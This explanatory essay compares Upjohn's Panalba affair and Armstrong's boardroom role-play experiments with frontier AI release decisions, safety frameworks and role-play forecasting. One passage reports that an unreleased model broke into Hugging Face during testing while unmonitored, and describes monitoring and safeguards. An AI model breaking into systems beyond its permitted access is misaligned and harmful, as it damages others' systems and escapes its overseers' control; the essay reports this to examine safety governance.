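# What experiments on executives and harmful products predict about AI release decisions

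## The decision to keep selling a product known to be harmful

Companies regularly learn that one of their products is hurting people, and their directors must then decide whether to withdraw it, change it or keep selling it as it is. Harm counts as known when people inside the company have evidence of it before the company makes that decision. Researchers have studied such decisions through court records, recall statistics and experiments in which managers play the directors. One of these experiments is based on a 1969 dispute over an antibiotic called Panalba. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face much the same choice when their staff or outside testers find that a model can do serious damage.

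### Upjohn and Panalba

The Upjohn Company began selling Panalba in 1957. Each capsule combined a fixed ratio of two antibiotics, tetracycline, which works against a broad range of infections, and novobiocin, which treats staphylococcus (staph) infections. Manufacturers introduced such mixtures as staph bacteria grew resistant to the most heavily used drugs, the historian Scott Podolsky wrote in a 2015 piece for Page 99 Test about his book *The Antibiotic Era*. Doctors liked the mixtures, partly because they could prescribe them without a careful diagnosis. By 1969, about 23,000 American doctors regularly prescribed Panalba.

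Upjohn's trouble started in 1962, when Congress required drug makers to show that their products worked as well as being safe, including drugs already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the National Academy of Sciences and its research council to review the older drugs. *FDA and Panalba* (Mintz, 1969), an article in *Science*, reports that all 30 members of the five expert panels agreed that no antibiotic mixture worked better than its ingredients taken separately, and that the mixtures should come off the market. Taking two antibiotics when one was enough at least doubled the risk of a bad reaction.

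Most of Panalba's harm came from novobiocin. The FDA's commissioner, Herbert Ley, told a Senate subcommittee in May 1969 that about one patient in five would have an allergic reaction to it, usually a rash. A smaller share suffered severe but temporary liver damage, and a few developed blood disorders. Upjohn had reported 12 deaths among Panalba users, 11 of them from blood disorders, and the FDA believed that the true numbers for any drug were far higher than the reported ones. The agency let novobiocin stay on sale by itself, with a boxed warning, for serious infections that safer drugs could not treat. Most members of one panel had wanted its oral form taken off the market entirely, according to an FDA notice in the Federal Register (2011).

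Patients got almost no benefit in exchange for these risks. Panalba contained half the usual dose of novobiocin, and Max McQueen, an FDA medical officer, concluded from Upjohn's own research that this was enough to harm patients but too little to help them. An FDA inspector had found that research in the company's files in March 1969. It was a set of controlled studies from 1960 and earlier, which Upjohn should have handed over in 1964 and again in 1966. In one of them, a double-blind trial of 50 pneumonia patients, Panalba did no better than tetracycline alone. In others, it left less of each drug in the blood than that drug did when taken by itself. Upjohn said it had withheld the studies because nobody could draw valid conclusions from them.

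On 1 May 1969, FDA officials told Upjohn that they would stop certifying Panalba and that the company would have to recall its stocks and write to doctors about the danger. Upjohn's managers knew about the harm from that day at the latest.

Upjohn and Squibb, which sold a similar mixture, had already been organising doctors. They gathered almost 3,500 letters of support, some of which repeated wording the companies had suggested. The FDA received ten letters supporting its position. On 5 May Upjohn's president and its Washington lawyer met Robert Finch, the cabinet secretary who oversaw the FDA, and asked him to let sales continue during a hearing, with no publicity and no warning letter to doctors. Finch's deputy proposed the same terms to the FDA that day, and on the morning of 9 May Finch ordered the hearing. He reversed the order that afternoon, soon after he learned that a congressional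 subcommittee would see the files. His defenders said that Upjohn's delegation had misled him about a promise the FDA had made.

Upjohn sued, and in July a federal judge in Kalamazoo ruled that the company had no automatic right to a hearing but barred the FDA from stopping sales until 30 days after it had answered Upjohn's objections. The FDA rejected the objections in August and issued its final order in September. Upjohn appealed, and the FDA agreed to hold off while the judges considered a stay. In *Upjohn Company v. Finch* (1970), the Sixth Circuit reviewed the 54 documents Upjohn offered as proof and found none of the adequate, well-controlled studies the law required. The court held that popularity with doctors could not substitute for such studies. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Looking at the history of antibiotic resistance*, the company went as far as the US Supreme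 Court and failed there too.

Upjohn had to stop selling Panalba in the United States in March 1970 but kept selling it abroad (Armstrong, 1977, *Social Irresponsibility in Management*). In 1968, the drug brought in about $1.5 million a month in the United States, some 12% of Upjohn's domestic gross income. If sales held at that rate, Upjohn sold about $15 million more of it in the ten months between the FDA's warning and the withdrawal.

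Upjohn's managers could have stopped selling Panalba while they disputed the FDA's complaint. They did have a case, which they made in court. The FDA had certified the drug as safe and effective in 1956 and had since passed more than 2,400 batches of it and its sister products, by Upjohn's count. The panel members stayed anonymous until July 1969, so the company could not question them. For the first few months, the FDA's complaint concerned effectiveness alone. But these arguments do not address the company's own pneumonia trial or the 12 deaths it had reported itself.

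It is harder to establish what Upjohn's directors told one another in those months. When J. Scott Armstrong, a professor at the Wharton School, turned the affair into the role-play now known as the Panalba case, he asked Upjohn for information to check his facts, but the company refused to answer. In the role-play, a group acts as the company's board and decides what to do about the drug. None of his 57 control groups took it off the market.

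### How an AI company decides to release a model

A release decision is the choice to launch, restrict, keep running or withdraw a model or feature. Upjohn needed the FDA's certificate to sell a batch of Panalba, whereas OpenAI's own leaders give final approval for its releases. They decide under a published safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it requires before release.

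Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability, matched them to protections, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on policies like this. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, centres on a safety roadmap and on risk reports with external review.

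Two OpenAI documents describe the whole sequence from tests to incident response in some detail. The *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, covers the company's own approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to meet Californian and European law.

Staff first test the model by running evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure whether it can do something dangerous, and by red-teaming it, which means attacking it on purpose to draw out bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a filing with the OECD, also lists outside collaborators as testers. The testers look at large cyberattacks, at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, at manipulation of the public, and at loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI sorts capability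 into tiers. For example, a model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat.

OpenAI counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm. The 12 deaths reported from Panalba, which occurred one at a time over a dozen years, would have fallen far below that threshold. Safety frameworks deal with catastrophes, so a company needs other ways to catch slow, scattered harm.

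Test results determine which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards ready before deploying it. A model has Critical capability if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during its development. If testers cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's practice has been to treat it as having done so. Staff next estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards working. If that risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model until it has added protection. If it is acceptable, staff record why, along with the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold.

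The file then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's internal safety leaders, which can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and OpenAI (2025) stated before that year's Paris AI summit that the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved the safety concerns. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

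When a company launches a model, it also publishes a report on what the testers found, usually called a system card. The company writes the report itself, largely about tests that it ran or commissioned. The report is still the best evidence outsiders have of what the company knew about the model's dangers on the day it went on sale, and Panalba's patients had nothing like it. Reports can become outdated, since later training or a new tool may change what a model can do. OpenAI has therefore committed, under European rules, to reconsider the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

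After launch, OpenAI continues monitoring with automated classifiers, human reviewers and investigations. Its incident plan covers everything from the first alert to a report to the authorities where the law requires one. For manipulation of the public, it relies mostly on this monitoring because it considers it more effective than testing before launch.

A company that finds a problem at this point has some options Upjohn lacked. Most frontier models run on the company's own servers, so engineers can block certain requests, limit the model to vetted customers, roll everyone back to an earlier version or retire the model, with no stock to collect from pharmacies. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download the trained parameters and nobody can recall the copies.

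Events in the summer of 2026 also showed that the decision starts well before launch. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) that no monitoring was running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. Separately, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical capability for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, tied the company's new safeguards to both events. The company paused one kind of training for about two weeks, put its largest run on hold and announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. It also made closer monitoring compulsory for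 its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing.

Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never placed a model at that level, and it promised stronger safeguards for the release. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it described separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

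### What the two decisions have in common, and where they differ

Directors of drug companies and AI companies both have to deal with evidence, duty, money, rivals and the board itself. Upjohn's managers had unanimous experts and their own failed trial, and found reasons to discount both. Ley called the dispute a conflict between commercial and therapeutic goals, which raises the question of whether directors have a duty only to shareholders or also to patients. The money at stake was about an eighth of Upjohn's domestic income, and rivals were ready to sell the single drugs to its patients. The vice president who wrote to doctors in January 1969, urging them to protest to the FDA, also sat on the board.

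The Panalba case differs from most AI cases because its harm had already happened, to people who could be counted. People had died, although the count was poor, and the neater figure of 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year comes from Armstrong's role-play, some details of which he says he made up. Much of the risk from AI is an estimate. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, it was inferring from tests what the model could do for an attacker, and it then had to judge how many attackers would get past the safeguards. A director can honestly doubt such an estimate in a way that Upjohn's directors could not doubt deaths their own company had reported. Keeping a risky model on sale is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement than keeping Panalba on sale was, and it will sometimes be the right decision.

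The Panalba case also differs from AI releases in the substitutes available. Tetracycline alone did what Panalba did, so patients who switched lost nothing and avoided the novobiocin, and every month of delay caused injuries that a recall would have prevented. An AI company that withdraws a model mostly sends its users to a rival's model with similar abilities and risks, and possibly weaker safeguards. Withdrawal therefore does less good, perhaps very little, and the argument that someone else will do it anyway, which was worthless as a defence of Panalba, becomes at least arguable. Some AI companies have already written this argument into their safety frameworks, in clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

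## The Panalba role-play: design and results

Armstrong chose Panalba for his role-play because he wanted a case in which a decision benefits shareholders, costs everyone else much more than shareholders gain, and would be defended by almost no outsider. With a milder case, people could have argued about whether the players had done anything wrong.

Armstrong thought social responsibility was too hard to define, so he defined irresponsibility instead. A manager acts irresponsibly when he accepts an option that he himself believes is inferior to another, after considering the effects on everyone. Usually this means one party gains at the expense of the whole. Because the definition depends on the manager's beliefs, a director who sincerely thinks the drug does good is not irresponsible under it, however many patients die. To see whether other people shared his definition, Armstrong asked 71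 students, faculty members and managers to write their own in 25 words or fewer. About a third wrote something close to his, and about 12% could not come up with anything. He then added a second test, under which an act is irresponsible if the vast majority of unbiased observers would agree that it is. This was the test he could check for Panalba.

Much later, *Effects of corporate social responsibility and irresponsibility policies* (Armstrong and Green, 2012) defined irresponsibility in a way closer to what the role-play can detect. It counted an action as irresponsible if managers would refuse to take it when acting for themselves, or if a reasonable person would expect it to do substantial net harm.

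The idea that a job could make decent people do harm came largely from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram ordered volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor, but the volunteers did not know that. In Armstrong's summary, virtually everyone went up to the maximum when they got no reaction from the victim. About a third stopped when they could hear him, and two-thirds when they sat in the same room. Armstrong therefore expected that directors who think they answer to the shareholders alone (the stockholder role) would harm customers out of duty, much as the volunteers obeyed the experimenter. He also expected that figures showing what each option costs customers and employees as well as shareholders, which he called social accounting, might restrain directors as the victim's cries had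 restrained some volunteers.

### Forty-five minutes as Upjohn's board

The person running a session gave each group an envelope containing seven roles: the chairman, the vice chairman, the president, two other executives, a marketing consultant from the Upjohn family and a stockholder who practised medicine. Each player put a name card on the table, then read a private sheet about his role and the background that everyone shared. The instruction was to "act as you would act if you were in the role". Players could improvise but not step out of the role.

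The background text is set in August 1969. The FDA has told Upjohn that it plans to ban Panalba and is allowing time for a final appeal. The drug earns roughly as much profit abroad as in the United States. Medical scientists estimate that switching patients to a competitor's drug would prevent 14 to 22 deaths a year. Competitors charge about the same price, and some of their drugs work just as well without serious side effects. Upjohn has no close substitute of its own, so it would lose Panalba's customers if the drug were banned.

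The board had 45 minutes to choose among five options. It could recall Panalba immediately and destroy it, stop production but sell what it had already made, or stop advertising and supply only the doctors who asked. It could also keep marketing the drug as effectively as possible until the ban took effect, or do that and take "legal, political, and other necessary actions" to prevent the ban, as Upjohn had done. A majority vote was enough, although the chairman was instructed to prefer consensus. The groups also had to decide what to do in foreign markets if the United States banned the drug, but the 1977 article contains no results for that decision.

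Armstrong and 32 others ran the exercise on 91 occasions between February 1972 and March 1977, and he ran about 40% of the groups himself. Of the 319 groups, 166 were in the United States, 109 in Sweden and the rest in Belgium, France, England, Canada, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Mexico. Students on undergraduate and graduate management courses made up 264 groups, and executives on training programmes made up the other 55. Armstrong estimates that almost 2,000 people played, or about six per group, so quite a few boards probably had at least one role unfilled.

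The players were all captive audiences, which Armstrong thought an advantage because people who volunteer for studies tend to be less authoritarian and more eager for approval. The teachers introduced the case as an exercise in making decisions in a crisis, usually in ungraded courses, and never hinted that performance would affect a grade. None of the players had heard of Panalba. After the play, but before any discussion, Armstrong asked 32 people from control groups what they thought the research was about, and 90% did not guess that it concerned social irresponsibility.

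### What each option costs

Some of the boards also received figures. Armstrong made these up, to make the extreme nature of the case obvious. They are losses in millions of dollars, at present value:

| Option | Stockholders | Customers | Employees | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall immediately | 20.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| Stop production, sell the stock | 13.0 | 13.6 | 1.8 | 28.4 |
| Stop promotion | 12.0 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 30.0 |
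| Continue until the ban | 11.0 | 19.6 | 1.0 | 31.6 |
| Fight the ban | 4.0 | 33.8 | 0.2 | 38.0 |

The customers' losses represent uncompensated deaths and illnesses. The employees' losses are wages and moving costs that severance pay and unemployment benefits do not cover.

Suppose a board fights the ban instead of recalling the drug immediately. Stockholders lose $4.0 million instead of $20.0 million, saving $16.0 million, and employees lose $0.2 million instead of $2.0 million, saving $1.8 million. Customers, who would have lost nothing under a recall, lose $33.8 million, a little over two dollars for each dollar stockholders save. Together, the three groups lose $16.0 million more than they would under a recall.

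The first and last steps along the range of options matter much more than the two in the middle. Selling the existing stock instead of destroying it saves stockholders $7.0 million and makes everyone together $6.4 million worse off. Fighting the ban instead of selling until it arrives has the same two effects. A board that stops production but sells the stock as a responsible compromise accepts $13.6 million of harm to customers, about 40% of what they would suffer if the company fought the ban.

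Armstrong described the underlying question as what a manager would do if he could earn $1 million for each customer he was willing to kill. The role-play's invented figures roughly match that amount. If fighting the ban gained the company one more year of sales, the $16.0 million would come to between $0.7 million and $1.1 million for each of that year's 14 to 22 deaths.

### What the groups decided

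Armstrong called fighting the ban highly irresponsible, the three options in the middle moderately irresponsible, and a recall free of irresponsibility. He ran four main versions of the game:

| Version | Groups | Fought the ban | Middle options | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Stockholder resolution | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Stakeholder resolution | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
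| Board with stakeholder representatives | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

The control groups received no statement about whom a director serves and no instruction to maximise profits. Of the 57 groups, 45 fought the ban, 12 chose an intermediate option, and none recalled the drug. The absence of recalls is consistent with a true recall rate of up to about 5%. Decisions did not differ between the 26 groups Armstrong ran and the 31 that other people ran.

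In the stockholder version, each role sheet had an extra paragraph about a 1950 board resolution, which stated that the board's duty was to represent the stockholders and that maximising profits would serve society best. These groups also saw the stockholders' column of the loss table. They decided almost exactly as the control groups had, and Armstrong took this as a sign that managers already follow the stockholder role without being told to.

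In the stakeholder role, directors answered to every group the firm depends on. A board resolution, also dated 1950, committed them to consider employees, creditors, stockholders, customers, suppliers, distributors and the local community. The resolution stated board policy, but players could ignore it. It also barred directors from serving the common good or society in general, so players who followed it were looking after the company's own customers and had no mandate for wider charity. Groups assigned this role saw the whole loss table.

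Only 13 of the 57 boards fought the ban, 7 recalled the drug, and the other 37 chose options in between. Armstrong did not break down those 37, so some may have stopped production that day while others kept marketing until the ban, but all of them kept selling Panalba. Even with a policy that mentioned customers and a table that put a price on their deaths, 88% of the boards did not recall the drug.

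On the fourth kind of board, representatives of the public, suppliers, consumers and employees replaced four of the usual members. Of the 59 groups with this board, 13 fought the ban and 17 recalled the drug. In the other stakeholder version, 13 of 57 groups fought the ban and 7 recalled the drug. Armstrong reports that the two versions did not differ significantly, which is true of the results as a whole. But a gap in recalls this large would arise by chance only about 3% to 5% of the time, depending on the test, so the representatives may well have made recalls more likely.

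Both stakeholder versions combined a new role with new figures, so Armstrong tried to find out which mattered. In the control condition, 30 groups had received the financial figures and 24 had received the full social accounting. The article leaves the remaining three unexplained. He expected the groups that saw the customers' losses to behave better, but they behaved slightly worse, though not significantly so.

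He gives no percentages for this comparison, but if 45 of the 57 control groups fought the ban, and the rate was higher among the 24 with social accounting than among the 30 without, then at least 19 of those 24 (79%) must have fought it. Their table showed that fighting would cost customers $33.8 million and leave everyone together worse off. The groups with the stakeholder resolution had the same table and the same seven roles, and 23% of them fought. This is the cleanest comparison in the study, because only the paragraph about the board's duty differs. Knowing the size of the harm made no detectable difference unless the players also saw it as their responsibility.

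Armstrong says that the change of role did not work by itself either, and that the two had to reinforce each other, but he gives no figures for the change of role alone. Armstrong and Green later recommended the combination, through codes of ethics that require fair treatment of stakeholders, backed by management support and stakeholder accounting.

In the control condition, no difference by nationality or age was statistically significant. Among the Swedish groups, 72% fought the ban, compared with 79% of the American groups and 90% of those from six other countries. Groups from executive courses, where the average age was generally above 30, fought it in 73% of cases, and the younger groups in 81%. The samples were small, with 18 Swedish groups, 10 from the six other countries and 15 from the executive courses, so the study could have missed a fairly large real difference. The figures do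 show that the result was not limited to American students.

### What people said they would do

The 71 people who had supplied definitions also read the Panalba background and an account of what Upjohn did. The company's conduct was socially irresponsible according to 97% of them, and the other 3% had no opinion. Only 2% said they would have made the same decision if they had been chairman, whereas nearly four in five of the control boards made it.

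The two groups differed in more than role. The questionnaire respondents answered alone, while the players had 45 minutes to reach agreement with other people. The questions also revealed to respondents that the subject was social irresponsibility, whereas most of the players did not know that anyone was studying it. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

Better evidence comes from 268 players whose views Armstrong collected before the game. He described the stockholder and stakeholder roles and asked which they would follow as managers. Of these players, 76% leaned towards the stakeholder role, 21% leaned towards the stockholder role, and 3% were undecided. After the game, before any discussion, they rated how they had behaved on a scale from –2 (stockholder) to +2 (stakeholder). The average in the control groups had fallen by 0.9 from before the game, to –0.4. With the stockholder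 resolution it had fallen by 1.7, to –1.0, and with either stakeholder version it barely moved and stayed above zero. On average, then, players in the control and stockholder groups reported acting less like stakeholders than their earlier views suggested. These ratings come from only 43 groups, nine of them control groups.

Many of the players seemed bothered by their decision. Armstrong saw some of them misread the information in a way that made the harm look smaller. Others told him they were only following their role. He did not find this convincing, because it was hard to get many players to follow the stakeholder role when he assigned it.

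Armstrong also tried the case on real directors, without the role-play. *The Case of the Detrimental Drug* (Armstrong, 1980) renames the drug "Wondola" and its maker the International Drug Corporation. *Directors & Boards* printed the case as a questionnaire in its Winter 1979 issue but received few replies. The editors then wrote to some readers and prominent people and published their responses. George Dillon, the chairman of Butler Manufacturing, chose an immediate recall, as did a planning director at a Detroit cancer centre. An Arizona lawyer wanted to stop production and promotion, sell the remaining stock to doctors who asked for it, and add a special warning. Dennis Livadas, a lawyer in Rochester, would have kept selling until the ban because he thought directors should look after profit while the government protects the public. The chairman of Toro declined to answer, saying a manager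 would need far more information. Nobody who chose an option wanted to fight the ban. But these are letters from a handful of people who signed their names, and only one of them answered as the head of a company.

### How far the materials push the players

The role sheets tilt the control board towards keeping the drug. The vice chairman was president when Upjohn launched Panalba and believes in it. The vice president has heard the idea of asking doctors to protest to the FDA, and thinks the drug must have some value because it has been prescribed for 13 years. The stockholder has prescribed it to his own patients for years and has seen nothing wrong. Armstrong counted these three as favourable to the drug and described two others, the executive vice president and the family consultant, as having no predisposition. That description is generous, because the executive vice president owns about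 25,000 Upjohn shares, and the consultant owns a considerable amount of stock and does most of his work for the company.

The president starts without a position, but he has heard two suggestions. An Upjohn lawyer thinks a Kalamazoo judge whom the president knows personally would issue an injunction against the FDA, and that the company could then keep the case in court for years. A lobbyist thinks political pressure might persuade the cabinet secretary to overrule the agency. No one's role sheet describes how to carry out a recall or gives him a reason to want one. If the president passes on what he has heard, the board has two worked-out plans for the worst option within the first few minutes.

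Armstrong replies that the real board looked like this. He and his colleagues modelled the roles on Upjohn's 1968 annual report and on Mintz's reporting, and improvised to fill some gaps. The injunction, the political pressure and the letters to doctors all happened. The tilt therefore helps in reconstructing Upjohn's decision, but it is a problem for the broader claim that managers bring the stockholder role with them, because the control and stockholder versions used the same seven role sheets. Their similar results, 79% and 76%, could mean that the players already had that role in mind, or that the sheets gave it to them.

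The role sheets alone cannot explain the result. Boards given the stakeholder resolution had the same three supporters of the drug, the same lawyer and the same lobbyist, and most of them did not fight a ban. However, the added paragraph may have worked partly as a hint about the purpose of the exercise. Armstrong checked whether players could guess his hypothesis, but only in the control version, which lacked that paragraph.

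Players could not choose to suspend sales and challenge the FDA in court. The only option that included an appeal also committed the board to marketing the drug as effectively as it could in the meantime, so players who wanted to challenge the FDA in good faith had to pick whichever option came closest. According to the president's sheet, a court victory would also help protect the company's other drugs from the FDA, which is a reason to litigate even for someone who cares little about Panalba. Some of the 45 control boards that fought may have voted mainly for the appeal, and the published results do not separate them from the rest.

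The background text also removes the ordinary selfish reasons to recall a product. Players read that bad publicity is extremely unlikely to significantly affect the long-term profits of Upjohn's other products, and the loss table assumes that nobody compensates the victims. A real board has to worry about lawsuits and customers who stop trusting the brand. Armstrong left these risks out on purpose so that the shareholders' interest would clearly favor one choice. The 79% is therefore a rate for boards that expect little financial harm from lawsuits or lost trust.

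In other respects the text leans the other way. It presents the experts as impartial and unanimous and the substitutes as equally good, and it gives almost no space to the company's view of the science. Upjohn never accepted that version. Its president, William Hubbard, told shareholders in 1979 that laboratory experiments had since found the combination better than either ingredient alone at limiting resistance in some microbes. The company's spokesman wrote to Armstrong that about thirty countries, including Britain, Canada and France, allowed the drug, and that Upjohn would fight the FDA in court again. A real director would have heard these arguments from colleagues he trusted, which would have made it easier to vote to fight. The Detroit planning director noticed that the case also gives 14 to 22 deaths a year without saying how many people take the drug. The number of users matters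 for judging how dangerous Panalba is, but it matters less for the decision, since the substitutes would have prevented those deaths anyway.

The board with stakeholder representatives is the hardest version to interpret because several things change at once. It keeps the chairman, the president and the doctor who owns stock. The four members who leave include two of the drug's three supporters and everyone with a stated number of shares. The four newcomers own no shares. Local papers report the public representative's decisions, and the national press reports the consumer representative's. If this board behaves better, Armstrong's design cannot show whether the cause is that customers have a voice, that the insiders have gone, or that outsiders are watching.

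Only one of this board's seven members, the consumer representative, has a clear reason to want a recall, so the board was not packed in favour of one. The suppliers do not care much either way, and the public representative expects only a minor effect on local jobs. The employee representative has a reason to oppose a recall, because a ban would eliminate about 200 of Upjohn's 5,000 jobs. Of the boards with this membership, 29% recalled the drug. Later research on real boards gives a better idea of how much such representatives affect decisions.

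Armstrong was also teaching with this material while he collected data from it. The classroom version, *The Panalba Role-Playing Case* (1976), was published seven months before the last sessions, with the stated purpose of making players examine how a role can lead them to act irresponsibly. Armstrong (1977), in *Designing and Using Experiential Exercises*, describes the ideal task as one that a learner tries to do well and then judges himself to have failed. Such an exercise teaches best when most groups get it wrong. This is not evidence that he adjusted the case until they did, but it is a reason to read 79% as the result of these particular materials and not as the share of all boards that would behave this way. Whether role-plays can forecast real decisions is a separate question with its own evidence.

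Armstrong ran 319 groups, but the four versions in his results add up to only 214. He did not publish the decisions of the other 105, about a third of the total, and the design does not explain the gap. He may have used some of them for a comparison he mentions without giving figures, in which the board takes on the stakeholder role but sees no social accounting. That version would be the easiest for a real company to copy, since it would only need to pass a resolution.

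## How well role-play forecasts real decisions

Armstrong used role-play to forecast decisions as well as to teach. Someone who wants to know whether a union will strike can have people play the union and the managers, let them negotiate, and count how many sessions end in a strike. If four out of five do, the forecast is an 80% chance of a strike. By that reasoning, since 79% of the control boards fought the Panalba ban, the experiment in effect forecast a 79% chance that Upjohn would fight it, although Upjohn had made its decision more than two years before the first session.

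Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, argues that experts forecast conflicts badly because they have to work out in their heads how each side will react to the other, while role-players act out the interaction. A role also changes how people read the facts. In one experiment he cites, people who received the same figures made quite different forecasts depending on whether the researchers had called them cost analysts or market analysts.

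### Tests on real conflicts

Armstrong and his assistants disguised real disputes. Some pairs of participants read about a dispute and predicted the result. Others role-played the two sides, preparing for 20 minutes and then meeting face to face until they agreed or ran out of time. In one case Philco, an appliance maker, asked a supermarket chain to join a scheme that gave shoppers a discount on a new appliance. The chain accepted, as it did in 75% of the role-plays, but only 3% of the people who gave an opinion had expected it to. On average across five cases, one of them Panalba, role-players matched the real decision 56% of the time and opinions matched it 16% of the time. Choosing at random would have matched it 25% of the time.

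*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared role-play with unaided judgement and with forecasts by game theorists, who study mathematically how people decide when the result depends on what others do. Green emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 sent back usable forecasts. Over six conflicts, role-players were right 64% of the time, game theorists 37% and people using their own judgement 28%.

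In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) dropped Panalba and added three conflicts, for a total of eight. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for these eight, with the 2002 figures for Panalba underneath.

| Conflict | Random choice | Own judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
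| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance sales in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average of the eight** | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |
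| Panalba | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts. Its most common outcome was the real one in seven of them, compared with three for the game theorists. Green and Armstrong had asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics, students and mediators, how accurate they expected each method to be. The typical answer was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

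Role-play's advantage seems to come from the interaction between players. When Armstrong gave 48 pairs the role descriptions and asked them to discuss the dispute from the decision makers' point of view, they forecast no better than pairs who had never seen the roles. Green and Armstrong's *Role Thinking* (2011) reports that novices who interacted in their roles were right 60% of the time over nine conflicts. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also covers structured analogies, in which forecasters work from similar past disputes and their outcomes. These forecasters were right 45% of the time, so comparable cases also help, though less.

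### How Armstrong and Green chose the conflicts

Nearly all of these disputes had ended before anyone role-played them. Armstrong recognized that a researcher looking for interesting past cases may pick the ones that surprised everybody, which experts will necessarily forecast badly. The table gives some reason to suspect this happened. In the first three conflicts, people using their own judgement did worse than chance, which would be unlikely in an ordinary sample of disputes.

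In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) tried to check whether his results depended on which conflicts he had chosen. He split the six conflicts into the three that people found easiest to predict and the three they found hardest, and role-play cut the error by about half in both groups (48% and 50%). This is reassuring about those six conflicts, but it doesn't show that they resemble the ones he left out.

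Other critics, including Paul Goodwin and Ido Erev and his colleagues, suggested that some kinds of conflict suit game theorists better than others. Green therefore picked his three new cases to match the kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. The game theorists improved to 39% on those cases, while role-play scored 63%. Green concedes that eight conflicts is a small sample, that he cannot show it is representative, and that he may have favoured conflicts with plenty of public information.

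Role-play produced one good forecast in advance. In 1982, six out of ten role-plays of the pay talks in American football ended in a strike, while 27% of opinions predicted one. Armstrong's forecast appeared in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* in July, well before the players walked out.

Green and Armstrong did almost all of this work, and they were not independent of each other. Armstrong discloses that he expected reviewers to reject Green's first paper, so, with the editor's permission, he told Green that the journal would accept it if he responded reasonably to their substantive concerns. Armstrong then praised the paper in an article printed directly after it. The results could still be right, and a gap this wide in every conflict probably reflects a real effect, but someone with no stake in the 62% figure needs to test it.

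### Why Panalba is the odd one out

Most of role-play's forecasting record does not apply to Panalba, because the method did well where two sides met and bargained. In the Panalba role-play, the board meets alone, and no one plays the FDA or the patients. Armstrong and Green both eventually excluded the case from their comparisons for this reason.

The Upjohn case is the only one in which the game theorists came out ahead, with 84% of 19 forecasts right against 76% of 83 role-plays. That difference is small enough to be luck, but role-play still added nothing over asking an expert. Green suggests an explanation from the economist Herbert Gintis, that people dealing with an anonymous market tend to behave as self-interested calculators, while people dealing with someone face to face often don't. If so, the simplest way to forecast the decision of a board like Upjohn's is to ask which option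 pays best.

The game theorists had some help, because Green sent them every role sheet, and the president's sheet contained the plans that Upjohn followed. The 64 people who predicted Upjohn's choice only 34% of the time, most of them economists, may have had less information, because Armstrong did not give role descriptions to all his judges.

Another problem with reading 76% as a success rate is that Upjohn decided only once. The figure is the share of groups that agreed with Upjohn's decision, so it doesn't measure what share of drug companies would have done the same.

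### Objections to the players and the setting

The players were whoever was present, mostly management students. Armstrong defends this by citing similar results from executive courses and arguing that casting matters less than people assume. A 1977 review of political role-playing found much the same results with experts and novices. Green could also check this on a small scale, because two of his groups in the nurses' dispute were people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. Both picked the real settlement, as did most of the student groups. None of these studies involved company directors, so experiments with serving directors are a better guide to how well students can stand in for them.

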